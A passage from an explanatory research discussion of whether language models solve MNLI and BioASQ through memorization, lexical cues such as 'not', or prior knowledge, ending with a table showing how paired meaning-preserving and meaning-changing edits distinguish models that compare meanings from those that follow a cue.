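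If memory had kept the models' answers stable, the stability should have disappeared on these items. But all eight language models were at least about as stable on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI, and less stable on the cue-free ones. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, dropping words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested. The cues in MNLI's small words therefore explain the stability much better than memory does.

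Some of the individual gaps are small, such as DeepSeek's 53% and 49%, and most items had only one human label. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so more of their text may have remained when only nouns and verbs were kept. That could explain part of the reversal, but not easily why models did worse on the same items without nouns.

The evidence on MNLI itself is more mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone and used it to identify the items that can be solved from cues. When nouns were removed, Qwen and both OLMo models lost fewer points on these items than on the rest, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more. It therefore remains possible that models whose training data are secret have memorized MNLI.

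With complete sentences, the models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right, only 1 to 5 points below their scores on the MNLI-style items. The experiment supports claim (a), that the models depend on the cues when little else is left, but it doesn't show that they rely heavily on them in ordinary sentences.

A model may also withstand the attack because it already knows the answers. In BioASQ, a model answers yes or no to a biomedical question using passages from the literature. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance, measured by AUROC. A simple classifier found no useful cues in the questions, so the models were most likely answering from what they already knew. That knowledge could have hidden any shortcut involving the passages.

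### What a pair of tests can establish

The hypothesis "The man is not asleep" contradicts the premise "A man is sleeping". One can test whether a model relies on the word "not" by changing the hypothesis to "The man is awake", which removes the word but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. One can also change the premise to "A man is jogging". The hypothesis still contains "not" but now follows from the premise, so the answer should change. Four simple models that all get the original right would respond as follows.

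| What the model does | "Not" removed, meaning kept | "Not" kept, meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the meanings | Same answer (right) | New answer (right) |
| Goes by "not" | New answer (wrong) | Same answer (wrong) |
| Always answers "contradiction" | Same answer (right) | Same answer (wrong) |
| Changes its answer after any edit | New answer (wrong) | New answer (right or wrong) |

Together, the two tests distinguish all four models. The meaning-preserving test alone doesn't separate the first from the third or the second from the fourth, while the meaning-changing test alone doesn't separate the second from the third and may not separate the first from the fourth. If a model passes both tests on many inputs, it responds to the relevant difference and doesn't need this cue to do so. If it fails both in the direction that the cue predicts, the cue is controlling its answers, and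 general instability or insensitivity can't explain the result. Real models mix these patterns, so here too the shifts in score matter more than the labels. Even a perfect result on both tests covers only the cue and the kinds of input tested.
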